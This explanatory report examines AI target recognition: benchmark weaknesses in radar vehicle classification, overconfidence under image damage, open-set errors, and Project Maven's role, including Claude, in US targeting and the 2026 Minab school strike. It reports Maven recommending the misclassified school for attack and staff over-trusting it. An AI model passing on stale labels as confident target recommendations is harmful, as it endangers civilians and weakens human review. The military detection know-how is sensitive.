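In 1995 and 1996, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners took radar images of military vehicles they had already identified, so they could be sure of the labels. The resulting public collection, MSTAR, is still a standard test of target recognition. General image models adapted to MSTAR now score 98% or 99%. But MSTAR shows only a few vehicles in a few places, and adapted models do much worse when the scene or the viewing angle changes. Military users, such as those of the US targeting programme Project Maven, can't keep either constant.

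MSTAR's images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions into one picture. SAR works at night and through cloud. But a tank in a SAR image is a grainy patch of bright points with a shadow, and looks very little like a tank in a photograph.

### From photographs to radar images

A general image model converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its contents. The least compute-intensive way to adapt it is to freeze the model and train only a small classifier on its features. This works poorly if the features leave out what distinguishes a tank from a truck. Training LoRA adapters or all of the weights changes the features. Before adapting the model in any of these ways, a developer can continue its general training on unlabelled radar images. The model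 learns to give similar features to cropped and distorted versions of the same image, so it can learn what radar images look like without anyone labelling the objects in them.

*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the Air Force Research Laboratory, compared these methods on ten radar tasks. Three tasks used MSTAR's vehicle types, and seven came from ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of civilian vehicles. The table shows results for DINOv2, a general model trained on web images, and for a version that Inkawhich trained further on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections. In the new-scenes task, the models were trained on 40 vehicle types in simple surroundings and tested on the same types in cluttered ones.

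| Adaptation | General model, all ten tasks | General model, new scenes | With further radar training, all ten tasks | With further radar training, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, label of the most similar training image | 29.5% | 6.2% | 61.6% | 20.8% |
| Frozen, small two-layer classifier | 47.5% | 8.6% | 63.8% | 19.8% |
| LoRA adapters | 71.7% | 23.0% | 73.5% | 27.1% |
| All weights retrained | 70.5% | 24.3% | 74.4% | 25.2% |

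Adaptation clearly improved the models, but none of these versions recognized much more than a quarter of the vehicles in new scenes. Another version reached 47.6% with LoRA, but its unlabelled training had also included 68,000 ATRNet-STAR images. Those images were a random 70% of the same collection used for the new-scenes test, so the training had probably included most of the test images, without their labels. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would recognize vehicles in places absent from its training.

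Specialization also made that version worse at recognizing vehicles in new scenes. It recognized 45.2% of them with its weights unchanged, but only 33.9% after all its weights were retrained on the simple scenes. On a different task, where training and test images came from the same scenes, retraining all the weights raised accuracy from 96.7% to 99.5%. A developer who ran only that test would not see that retraining can reduce accuracy in new scenes.

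Some systems avoid fine-tuning. In *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2025), Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues describe one that lets the user define a target just before use, with a few words or example images. They first applied it to finding unexploded ordnance on runways. Such a system depends on the general model's features, which Inkawhich found to be weak for radar.

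### What 98% on MSTAR measures

Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, adapted LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They used a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights so that training fits on one graphics card. Training changed only 4.2 million weights, about 0.06% of the total. The model learned to label 11 kinds of object from 3,112 images: eight combat vehicles, a truck, a bulldozer and a simple geometric test object. The 2,778 test images showed the same kinds of object from an angle 2 degrees lower.

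The best version was right 98.2% of the time, but the researchers chose it by its score on the test images. The five versions they saved after the first pass through the data averaged 95.8%. In a second experiment, the model had to write a short description, such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", and three separate runs averaged 97.7%. The researchers did not use test scores to choose these versions, so a figure near 98% is realistic for this test.

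The test is narrow, though. Ramirez and colleagues list one serial number for each type, so the model apparently had to recognize the same 11 objects it had trained on, from a slightly different angle. It most often confused the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, the only two vehicles whose radar data the researchers had converted to JPEG images themselves. They suspect that the model had learned traces of the conversion or of the collection site. One version also output made-up vehicle names, such as "D-214" and "DMP-28".

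Fine-tuning also made the model worse at answering questions. When the researchers asked whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, the model nearly always replied with one of its memorized descriptions. A reviewer who asked it to explain a doubtful identification might therefore get the same identification again instead of an explanation.

The 98% score on MSTAR is the share of known objects that the model named correctly. The test contained no empty ground, decoys or unlisted vehicles, so the score is compatible with either a low or a high false-positive rate. Suppose the model examines 10,000 objects, 20 of them tanks, and flags 98% of the tanks. If it also flags 2% of the harmless objects, it raises about 200 false alarms, and 9% of its alarms are real. If it flags 20% of the harmless objects, only 1% of its alarms are real.

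Other tests fill some of these gaps. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes a separate test of vehicles hidden under foliage, netting or special camouflage, although it covers only seven types, mostly in close-up photographs taken from the ground. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) used new, military-relevant images with small and partly hidden objects, but put tanks, cars and buses in a single "vehicle" class, so mistaking every bus for a tank would not lower a model's score.

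### The ground around the vehicle

A network can identify most of the vehicles in MSTAR from the ground around them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. It identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.1% for the same kind of network on whole images. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently looks similar in the training and test images. Researchers have known about this for two decades, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that large networks kept relying on the ground even after an adjustment to its brightness relative to the vehicle.

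*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) argues that good results under MSTAR's ideal conditions don't show that the recognition problem is solved, and offers images from five scenes instead. But with the vehicle removed from these images, Shaya's network still picked the correct type out of 40 63.3% of the time. This test divides the images at random, so nearly identical views of a vehicle can end up in both the training and test sets. In the test on new scenes, the ground no longer helped the network identify the vehicle.

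| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Accuracy in new scenes rose by 8 points when the network was given only the square around the vehicle, so the background outside the square had been causing some of its errors. That background explains only a small part of the drop in new scenes, because accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% without it. Some of the remaining drop may come from ground inside the square. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45, so roughly two thirds of the square was ground.

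Training on radar images doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Shaya repeated the MSTAR test with SARATR-X, a model that had already been trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the other network's 99.1% on whole images but scored higher, 79.2%, when the vehicle was blanked out.

### Confidence in degraded images

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's confidence dropped with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested whether this happens in 16 encoders, the parts of image models that extract features from an image. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers froze each encoder, trained a simple classifier on clean images of places such as forests and harbours, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.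 The table shows average accuracy over four datasets.

| Damage to the image | Clean | Grade 3 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Nearly all the models became more overconfident as the cloud grade rose. At grade 5, cloud covers the whole image, so no model could be expected to do well, but a trustworthy one would have low confidence. On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 for both kinds of trained encoder. Under grade 3 cloud, it rose to 0.24 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs and 0.40 for those trained on satellite or aerial images.

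The best-calibrated encoder on clean images was often not the best on damaged ones. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Among the 120 pairs formed by the sixteen encoders, about 70% kept their order for accuracy between clean images and grade 3 cloud (τ = 0.39), but only about 54% kept their order for calibration (τ = 0.07), barely more than chance. Sixteen encoders are too few to estimate any single value precisely, but the rankings were also poorly preserved under noise and blur. Calibration on clean images would therefore tell a buyer almost nothing about which model to trust under cloud.

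The usual fixes helped little. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left the satellite-trained encoders' ECE at 0.40 under grade 3 cloud. Switching to a Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Setting aside the least confident 10% of verdicts improved accuracy less as image damage worsened, and eventually not at all. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer would therefore fail on badly damaged images, where review matters most.

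The researchers tentatively suggest that training on satellite images makes features too stable. If the features barely change when cloud covers the scene, the classifier's input contains no sign of the problem. But the evidence is a correlation among models that also differ in size and design, and one encoder with stable features was the least overconfident of all.

Earlier work at Los Alamos National Laboratory was more encouraging. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Learning Models*, Skurikhin, Gopalan and Klein (2023) took networks trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only their final layers on satellite scenes. These networks were more accurate and better calibrated than networks trained only on the satellite scenes, even when the researchers rotated the images or changed their brightness and contrast, though these changes are much milder than heavy cloud. Neither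 study fine-tuned a whole encoder, so it is still unknown how that would affect confidence in damaged images.

### A name for every object

Most classifiers must choose one of the types they have learned. They compute a score z for each type and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

P(type k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model's probabilities add up to 100% whatever the image shows. Suppose a model trained to recognize ten types of military vehicle is shown a school bus, and gives "truck" a score of 5 and each of the other nine types a score of 1. It then reports "truck" with 86% confidence. If the scores were −5 and −9, the answer would still be 86%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The 86% therefore means only that the bus looks more like a truck than like the other nine types, and it may not look much like any of them.

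Uneven training data makes the forced choice worse. Shaya trained a network on images of 40 vehicle types taken from 15 degrees above the horizon. For 30 of those types, the training data also included images from 60 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees, the network labeled 89.5% of the images of the other ten types as one of the 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It correctly identified those ten types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images from 60 degrees. The network seems to have learned to label anything seen from that angle as one of the 30. Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but the experiment counted only which types the network chose, not the probabilities it assigned to them.

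If the same effect occurs in military data, it could put civilians at risk. A developer might collect images of enemy vehicles from every angle but civilian ones from only a few, and the model could then label an unfamiliar view of a civilian truck as an enemy vehicle. Because the viewing angle is always known, Shaya suggests having software check how close the nearest training images of each candidate type are to that angle, and send the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

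Another approach is to reject any input the model classifies with low confidence. This fails for unknown objects that closely resemble known ones. In a test on bird photographs, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that a classifier built on DINOv2 wrongly accepted 16% of unknown birds as known species. It accepted 44% of the unknown birds that it classified with at least 90% confidence.

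Radar researchers call objects that can be mistaken for targets confusers. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) train a network to produce strong features for targets and weak ones for a few example confusers. The system labels an object as a target only if its features are strong enough, which uses information about overall strength that softmax discards. The researchers test the system on confusers that weren't in the training data. They set the strength threshold to maximize the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets rejected, which ignores the base rate and the harm that each kind of mistake does.

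A detector that searches a whole scene must also tell unknown objects from background. A drone has to avoid an unfamiliar aircraft, for example, but can ignore a patch of cloud. In *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025) added a small network that sorts detections into known objects, unknown objects and background. Its inputs include the detector's confidence and a measure of how typical an object's features are of each known type. On images from real flights, the network's area under the ROC curve, averaged over pairs of these categories, was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the detector's confidence alone. The network also raised the detector's average precision on known objects from 49.3% to 58.7%.

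The small network had trained on unknown objects from the same flight data, but a developer can't collect realistic examples of an object that nobody expects. When the researchers trained it on everyday photographs instead, it still scored about 0.95 at separating both kinds of object from background, but only 0.72 at telling known objects from unknown ones.

### Varied harmless cases

Even a familiar category such as "harmless" may contain very different things, and a medical study shows how much this can matter. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on finding bowel injuries in abdominal scans of accident victims. In the training data, 2.3% of patients had such an injury. The study compared 50 patients with nothing wrong in the abdomen to 58 who had no bowel injury but had damage to the liver, spleen or kidneys. Two of the models, MedCLIP and RadDINO,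 are medical foundation models whose general training was mostly on chest images. The other three were trained specifically for this task. In the table, d′ and c compare the patients with bowel injuries to those with other organ damage.

| Model | Healthy abdomens flagged | Other injuries flagged | Bowel injuries caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, no further training | 16% | 67% | 90% | 0.86 | −0.88 |
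| RadDINO, frozen with a new classifier | 0% | 50% | 79% | 0.79 | −0.40 |
| Basic task-specific network | 4% | 45% | 74% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| Task-specific transformer | 0% | 24% | 43% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Competition-winning ensemble | 0% | 12% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Every model had a higher false-positive rate for patients with other injuries than for patients without them, and the foundation models' rates rose most, by 50 and 51 percentage points. The base rate can't explain this, since neither group had any bowel injuries. Raythatha and colleagues think the foundation models detect that something is wrong but not which organ is affected.

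Their conclusion that task-specific training reduces this confusion is less well supported. Most of the models have a similar d′, and the foundation models have the lowest thresholds, which alone would produce more false positives among hard cases. The patients with healthy abdomens also came from the training data, which probably improved the results of every model except MedCLIP. MedCLIP's rise from 16% to 67% is therefore the clearest evidence that other injuries cause false alarms.

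The overall false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmless cases:

F = w × F(hard) + (1 − w) × F(easy)

Here w is the share of harmless cases that are hard. The researchers project that about 3% of the foundation models' alarms would be real at a base rate of 2.3%, but this assumes that every patient without a bowel injury has an injury to another organ. For RadDINO, the formulas give about 4% if all of these patients have another injury, 7% if half do, and 27% if a tenth do. A military model's false alarms would likewise depend on how many of the harmless images it processes show trucks rather than empty fields.

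Training on the right harmless cases can reduce false alarms, according to a vendor's own account. Scale AI's *Machine Perception for Human Protection* (2025) describes a camera system that warns a US Air Force base when unauthorized boats enter its waters. An open-source detector produced more false alarms than useful alerts, and mistook pylons in the water for boats. Scale trained its own model on 44,000 labelled objects from video of the site. This model did not flag the pylons, but it labelled cars and trucks on a bridge as dredges, ships that dig up the seabed. After Scale added another 44,000 labels, mostly of types that its first model had performed poorly on, the new model did not flag the traffic.

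These results suggest that local data can remove specific, recurring false positives. Scale AI published no hit rates or false-positive rates, so readers can't tell how many boats the final model missed or how many other false alarms remained. The labels came from one waterway, though Scale AI writes that the system can be deployed anywhere in the world. New scenes were the hardest of the ten tasks for all four encoders that Inkawhich adapted with LoRA.

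## AI in US military targeting: Project Maven and the strike on the Minab school

The US military began using AI to find targets in 2017, when a Pentagon team set up Project Maven to search drone video. By 2026 the programme had grown into the Maven Smart System, which helped American staff select and rank thousands of targets in the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials traced the mistake to an outdated record, not to a model that misread an image. But Maven affected how fast staff assembled target lists, and therefore how much time anyone had to notice the error.

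### From drone video to target lists

Maven was first used for object detection. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it used computer vision to sort through drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaces eight or nine separate systems. An officer can select a target on the screen, see which unit is best placed to hit it, and choose the weapon and the line of attack.

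In late 2024 the system gained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much of this work Claude does. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes language models that scan and summarize documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters for testing the system, because leaving something out of a summary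 is a different kind of mistake from ranking a school above a radar station.

### Detection, nomination and approval

Detecting an object means deciding, for example, that a patch of an image shows a vehicle. Nominating a target means proposing that a particular vehicle or building is military and worth attacking. Approving a strike means deciding to attack it, given the rules, the available weapons and the civilians nearby. Each decision can produce its own false positives. A model that mistakes a tractor for a tank makes a detection error, while an officer who nominates a school as a naval building makes a nomination error, which even a perfect detector of buildings would not have prevented.

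Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the six phases of targeting in US doctrine. In the second phase, target development, staff are supposed to confirm that a target is military, and in the fourth the commander decides. A former senior defence official said in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) that legal advisers review the nominations and a three-star commander usually approves them. These steps apply whether a person or a program suggested the target.

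### What is public about the models

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven predate the version used in Iran. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of a March 2026 Military Times report, gives Maven an overall accuracy of about 60% in identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg published the same figures in February 2024, before Claude was added to the system.

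The figures also leave out false-positive rates, which a buyer would need to know. Suppose 60% is Maven's hit rate and 84% is the analysts'. If Maven wrongly flagged 1% of harmless objects and the analysts 40%, Maven would have a d′ of 2.6 and the analysts only 1.2, making Maven a much better detector. If the false-positive rates were swapped, Maven's d′ would be 0.5 and the analysts' 3.3.

Some of Maven's image models had specialized training. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven's developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. This finding concerns the early versions and does not establish whether the developers fine-tuned general models or trained new ones from scratch.

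In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. It said they understood intelligence documents better and refused less often when handling classified material. The first claim is about discrimination, and the second is about a moved threshold for refusing work, not for calling something a threat. In their accounts of the Iran war, Klare, Albergotti and the Washington Post do not specify which version of Claude Maven used or whether anyone had trained it further on targeting. They also give no hit rate, false-positive rate or calibration for it. Nobody can therefore use the war as evidence that fine-tuning made a targeting model better or worse.

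### The strike near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson.

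The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the false positive came afterwards, when someone judged the vehicle to be a threat. It is unclear whether Maven had labelled it as anything more than a vehicle, or what else the commander knew. The commander had good reason to expect enemy reinforcements and little time to check. But without Maven, the commander might never have had to make a judgement about the vehicle.

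### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017. In the two years after that, according to Shabibi, recorded US strikes there rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect an increase in the average to 0.52. With totals this small, one or two very deadly strikes could produce that increase.

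Shabibi (2026), in the Intercept version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either, because the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which gave commanders more freedom to strike and relaxed the protections for civilians. Later that year the administration loosened its general rules for strikes outside war zones. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without Maven.

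Information about which strikes used Maven is classified. Separating Maven's effect from that of the rules would require comparing strikes with and without it under the same rules. Even that comparison could be skewed, because commanders might have used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab was in a building that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Washington Post found a play area in satellite images from 2017. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school also had a website and that the base was still in use less than 100 yards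 away.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Nobody had updated the entry for the school, which the DIA still classed as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) reportedly set the strike's coordinates using DIA data without checking the data against current images.

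An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes, recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the warning never reached the commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In a July letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate target".

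Several reviews add little protection if every reviewer relies on the same entry, because their errors will be almost perfectly correlated. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The fence, the entrances and the play area were already there by then, so newer images may not have been needed to catch the error. Albergotti's sources say that the changes were subtle, and that a reviewer who did not compare images from different years had little reason to doubt the label.

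A record like this becomes less reliable with age even if it was correct when someone wrote it. If a share r of military buildings changes to civilian use each year, the share of records that are still right after t years is

share still right = (1 − r)^t

If r is 1%, about 10 of 1,000 records are wrong after one year and 96 after ten. The 1% is illustrative, but because errors accumulate, a target list compiled over decades needs more checking than a new one.

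This is not a calibration failure in a model. A database entry that labels a building "naval facility" has no probability attached, and even a model with perfect discrimination would repeat the label if it had only that entry. Confidence becomes a problem when people trust a ten-year-old entry as much as a new one.

Some details are still uncertain. One person told the Washington Post that officials had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Staff had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the war, and it was not clear whether the school was among them.

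Counts of the dead also differ. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, the mission's chair, Sara Hossein, had given a figure of more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, a total of 182, while Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Some of the disagreement may come from confusion over whether 168 was the total or the number of children. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch matched some names on victim lists with labels on body bags and caskets, which supports part of the count but not any one total.

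### Time and staff for review

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. The school, by contrast, had been in the same place for ten years, so the time pressure in that strike came from the plan for the opening day.

According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers usually look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether anyone requested one for Minab. A separate, optional step called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that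 the older targets may not have received an updated check.

US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that this volume could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts who work at CENTCOM. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017.

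The table shows how many people it would take to check every target within one day, if each works a 12-hour shift. It uses the reported figure of 1,000 targets for the first day.

| Time spent on each target | 1,000 targets | 342 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14 people | 5 people |
| 4 hours | 333 people | 114 people |

Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and that an internet search could have prevented the strike. Ten minutes might have been enough for that search, and 14 people could have made one for each of 1,000 targets in a day. The same team would need 24 days to spend four hours per target examining old and new images. That is feasible for a list drawn up well in advance, but not for one that grows until the last moment. The speed of targeting and the number of targets therefore limit which checks are possible, but they don't explain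 why nobody made the internet search.

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. The alerts appeared in the software that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to bypass them to a rush to provide targets at the start of the war and to what two sources called "expediency".

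The usefulness of an alert depends on how many records have one. If 100 of 1,000 records have alerts and those 100 include most of the errors, staff can check them first and find most of the errors in a tenth of the time. If 900 have alerts, the search is barely narrower, and the cry-wolf effect may lead staff to ignore them. But that many alerts would also be a good reason to delay any strikes on fixed buildings that could wait.

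The laws of war set a threshold for such cases. According to Just Security, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must presume a school to be civilian if in doubt. The presumption protects a school only if someone in the targeting process knows or suspects that the building is one.

### Blaming the data or blaming Maven

Early accounts mostly blamed people and data. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. They also thought that Maven's AI mattered less for a fixed site than for unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the building was probably on a target list long before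 generative AI.

Bloomberg's report in September described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

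These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong, the software passed the error on, and people approved it. The accounts differ on how much the software's recommendation added to people's confidence. People might doubt an old database entry on its own but find it more convincing on a ranked list from an advanced system. Just Security suggests that AI may have given the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

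Suppose 90% of records of a certain age are still correct, so the odds that a building listed as military is military are 9 to 1. If Maven recommends the building from that record and has no other evidence about the building's use, the odds are still 9 to 1. An officer who treats the recommendation as independent evidence, nine times as likely for a military building as for a civilian one, will multiply the odds to 81 to 1 and be about 99% sure. The officer's judgement would be miscalibrated because it counts the same record twice, even if the model is well calibrated.

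Whether this happened at Minab is unknown. Anonymous sources describing a review that the Pentagon had not published by late October said staff relied too much on Maven, which would be a case of automation bias. These sources may have an interest in blaming the software or the people who used it, and the officials who blamed the old data may want to protect a programme they consider a success. The review would need to show which reviewers saw the recommendation, what else they looked at, and whether they had been more suspicious of targets from other sources. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, had said in March that people always would. Neither statement settles the question, because a person can make the final decision and still rely almost entirely on the list.

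### What the military learned afterwards

After a strike, the military usually assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its target. According to Cohen, they had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, although Cohen's sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike.

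A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by someone outside CENTCOM, was meant to replace the third stage. That investigator submitted findings in April. But Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see the interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. The delay affects more than accountability, because if other records had gone out of date in the same way, the staff best placed to find them did not have the details of this case that would have shown them what to look for.

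CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder mentions one possible form of this, an automatic comparison of each target with public services such as Google Maps. Such a checker would also be a detector, but of civilian sites on a list of supposed military ones. Its threshold for flagging a site should be very low, because a false positive would only require a second look, while a miss could lead to a strike on a school full of children.

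Suppose ten records on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the checker has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It would flag about 59 targets for review, nine of them real mistakes. At four hours per target, twenty people could review the flagged targets within a day, while reviewing the whole list in that time would take 333 people. The checker would have to use evidence that did not come from the target database, or it would approve the same wrong entries. Commanders would also have to hold their fire on the flagged targets until someone had reviewed them. They did not do this with the alerts they already had in February.

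## Tests that could catch a worse detector before it is used

Fine-tuning can raise a detector's scores on a balanced test while making it worse at telling threats from harmless items. In an invented example, a general model flags 60% of threats and 2% of harmless items. After fine-tuning, it flags 90% of threats and 20% of harmless items.

| | General model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 79% | 85% |
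| F1 on a balanced test | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| d′ | 2.31 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| False positives in 10,000 items, 1% of them threats | 198 | 1,980 |
| Share of those alarms that are real | 23% | 4% |

Fine-tuning has lowered d′, but a developer who looked only at accuracy and F1 would release the fine-tuned model. If the bell curves have equal widths, lowering the general model's threshold until it too flagged 20% of harmless items would have caught about 93% of threats without any training. Where 1% of items are threats, the fine-tuned model catches 30 more threats in every 10,000 items than the general model does at its original threshold, but raises 1,782 more false alarms, or about 59 for each extra threat.

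Several tests could reveal a worse detector before anyone relies on it. Most need only computer time and a good set of labelled items, but the last needs people.

### Run both models on the same items

The developer should run the general model and the specialized one on the same new items and save each model's score for every item, not just its verdict. If the items differ, one model may do better only because it got easier ones. The instructions should also be identical, because changing the wording can move a language model's threshold. SuperIntel skipped this comparison when it tested its specialized model for finding code flaws.

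The developer can use the saved scores to draw both ROC curves and compare hit rates at the same low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the general model in the example catches 60% of threats and the fine-tuned model catches 53%. At 0.1%, they catch 22% and 17%. The developer should choose the rate in advance, based on how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to pick whichever rate favours the new model.

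A model can have a high area under the ROC curve and still perform poorly at strict thresholds. Suppose a third model gives harmless items an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and threats an average of 2 with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Its area is 0.96, slightly higher than the general model's 0.95. But a few harmless items score higher than almost all threats, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the third model catches only about 1.5% of threats, compared with the general model's 22%.

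Comparing performance curves across all thresholds would show when a model has only moved its threshold, as several models fine-tuned to detect software flaws had. This comparison can't reveal a weakness on kinds of items that the test doesn't include.

### Add hard negatives and unfamiliar conditions

The next test therefore adds harmless items that resemble threats, as well as examples from places, seasons and sensors absent from the training data. The developer should hold back whole locations or recordings for testing, because a random split can put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets.

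A test should measure the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless item. Suppose a tenth of the harmless items in the invented test are hard negatives. The general model flags 1% of the easy items and 11% of the hard ones, and the fine-tuned model flags 15% and 65%, which gives the overall rates of 2% and 20%. At a checkpoint where half of the harmless vehicles look like military ones, the overall rates would rise to 6% and 40%.

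Testing on hard negatives can find a model that has learned to recognize the background, or that flags anything with tracks. But someone has to think of the hard negatives first, and an enemy may use a decoy nobody thought of.

### Recalculate for several base rates

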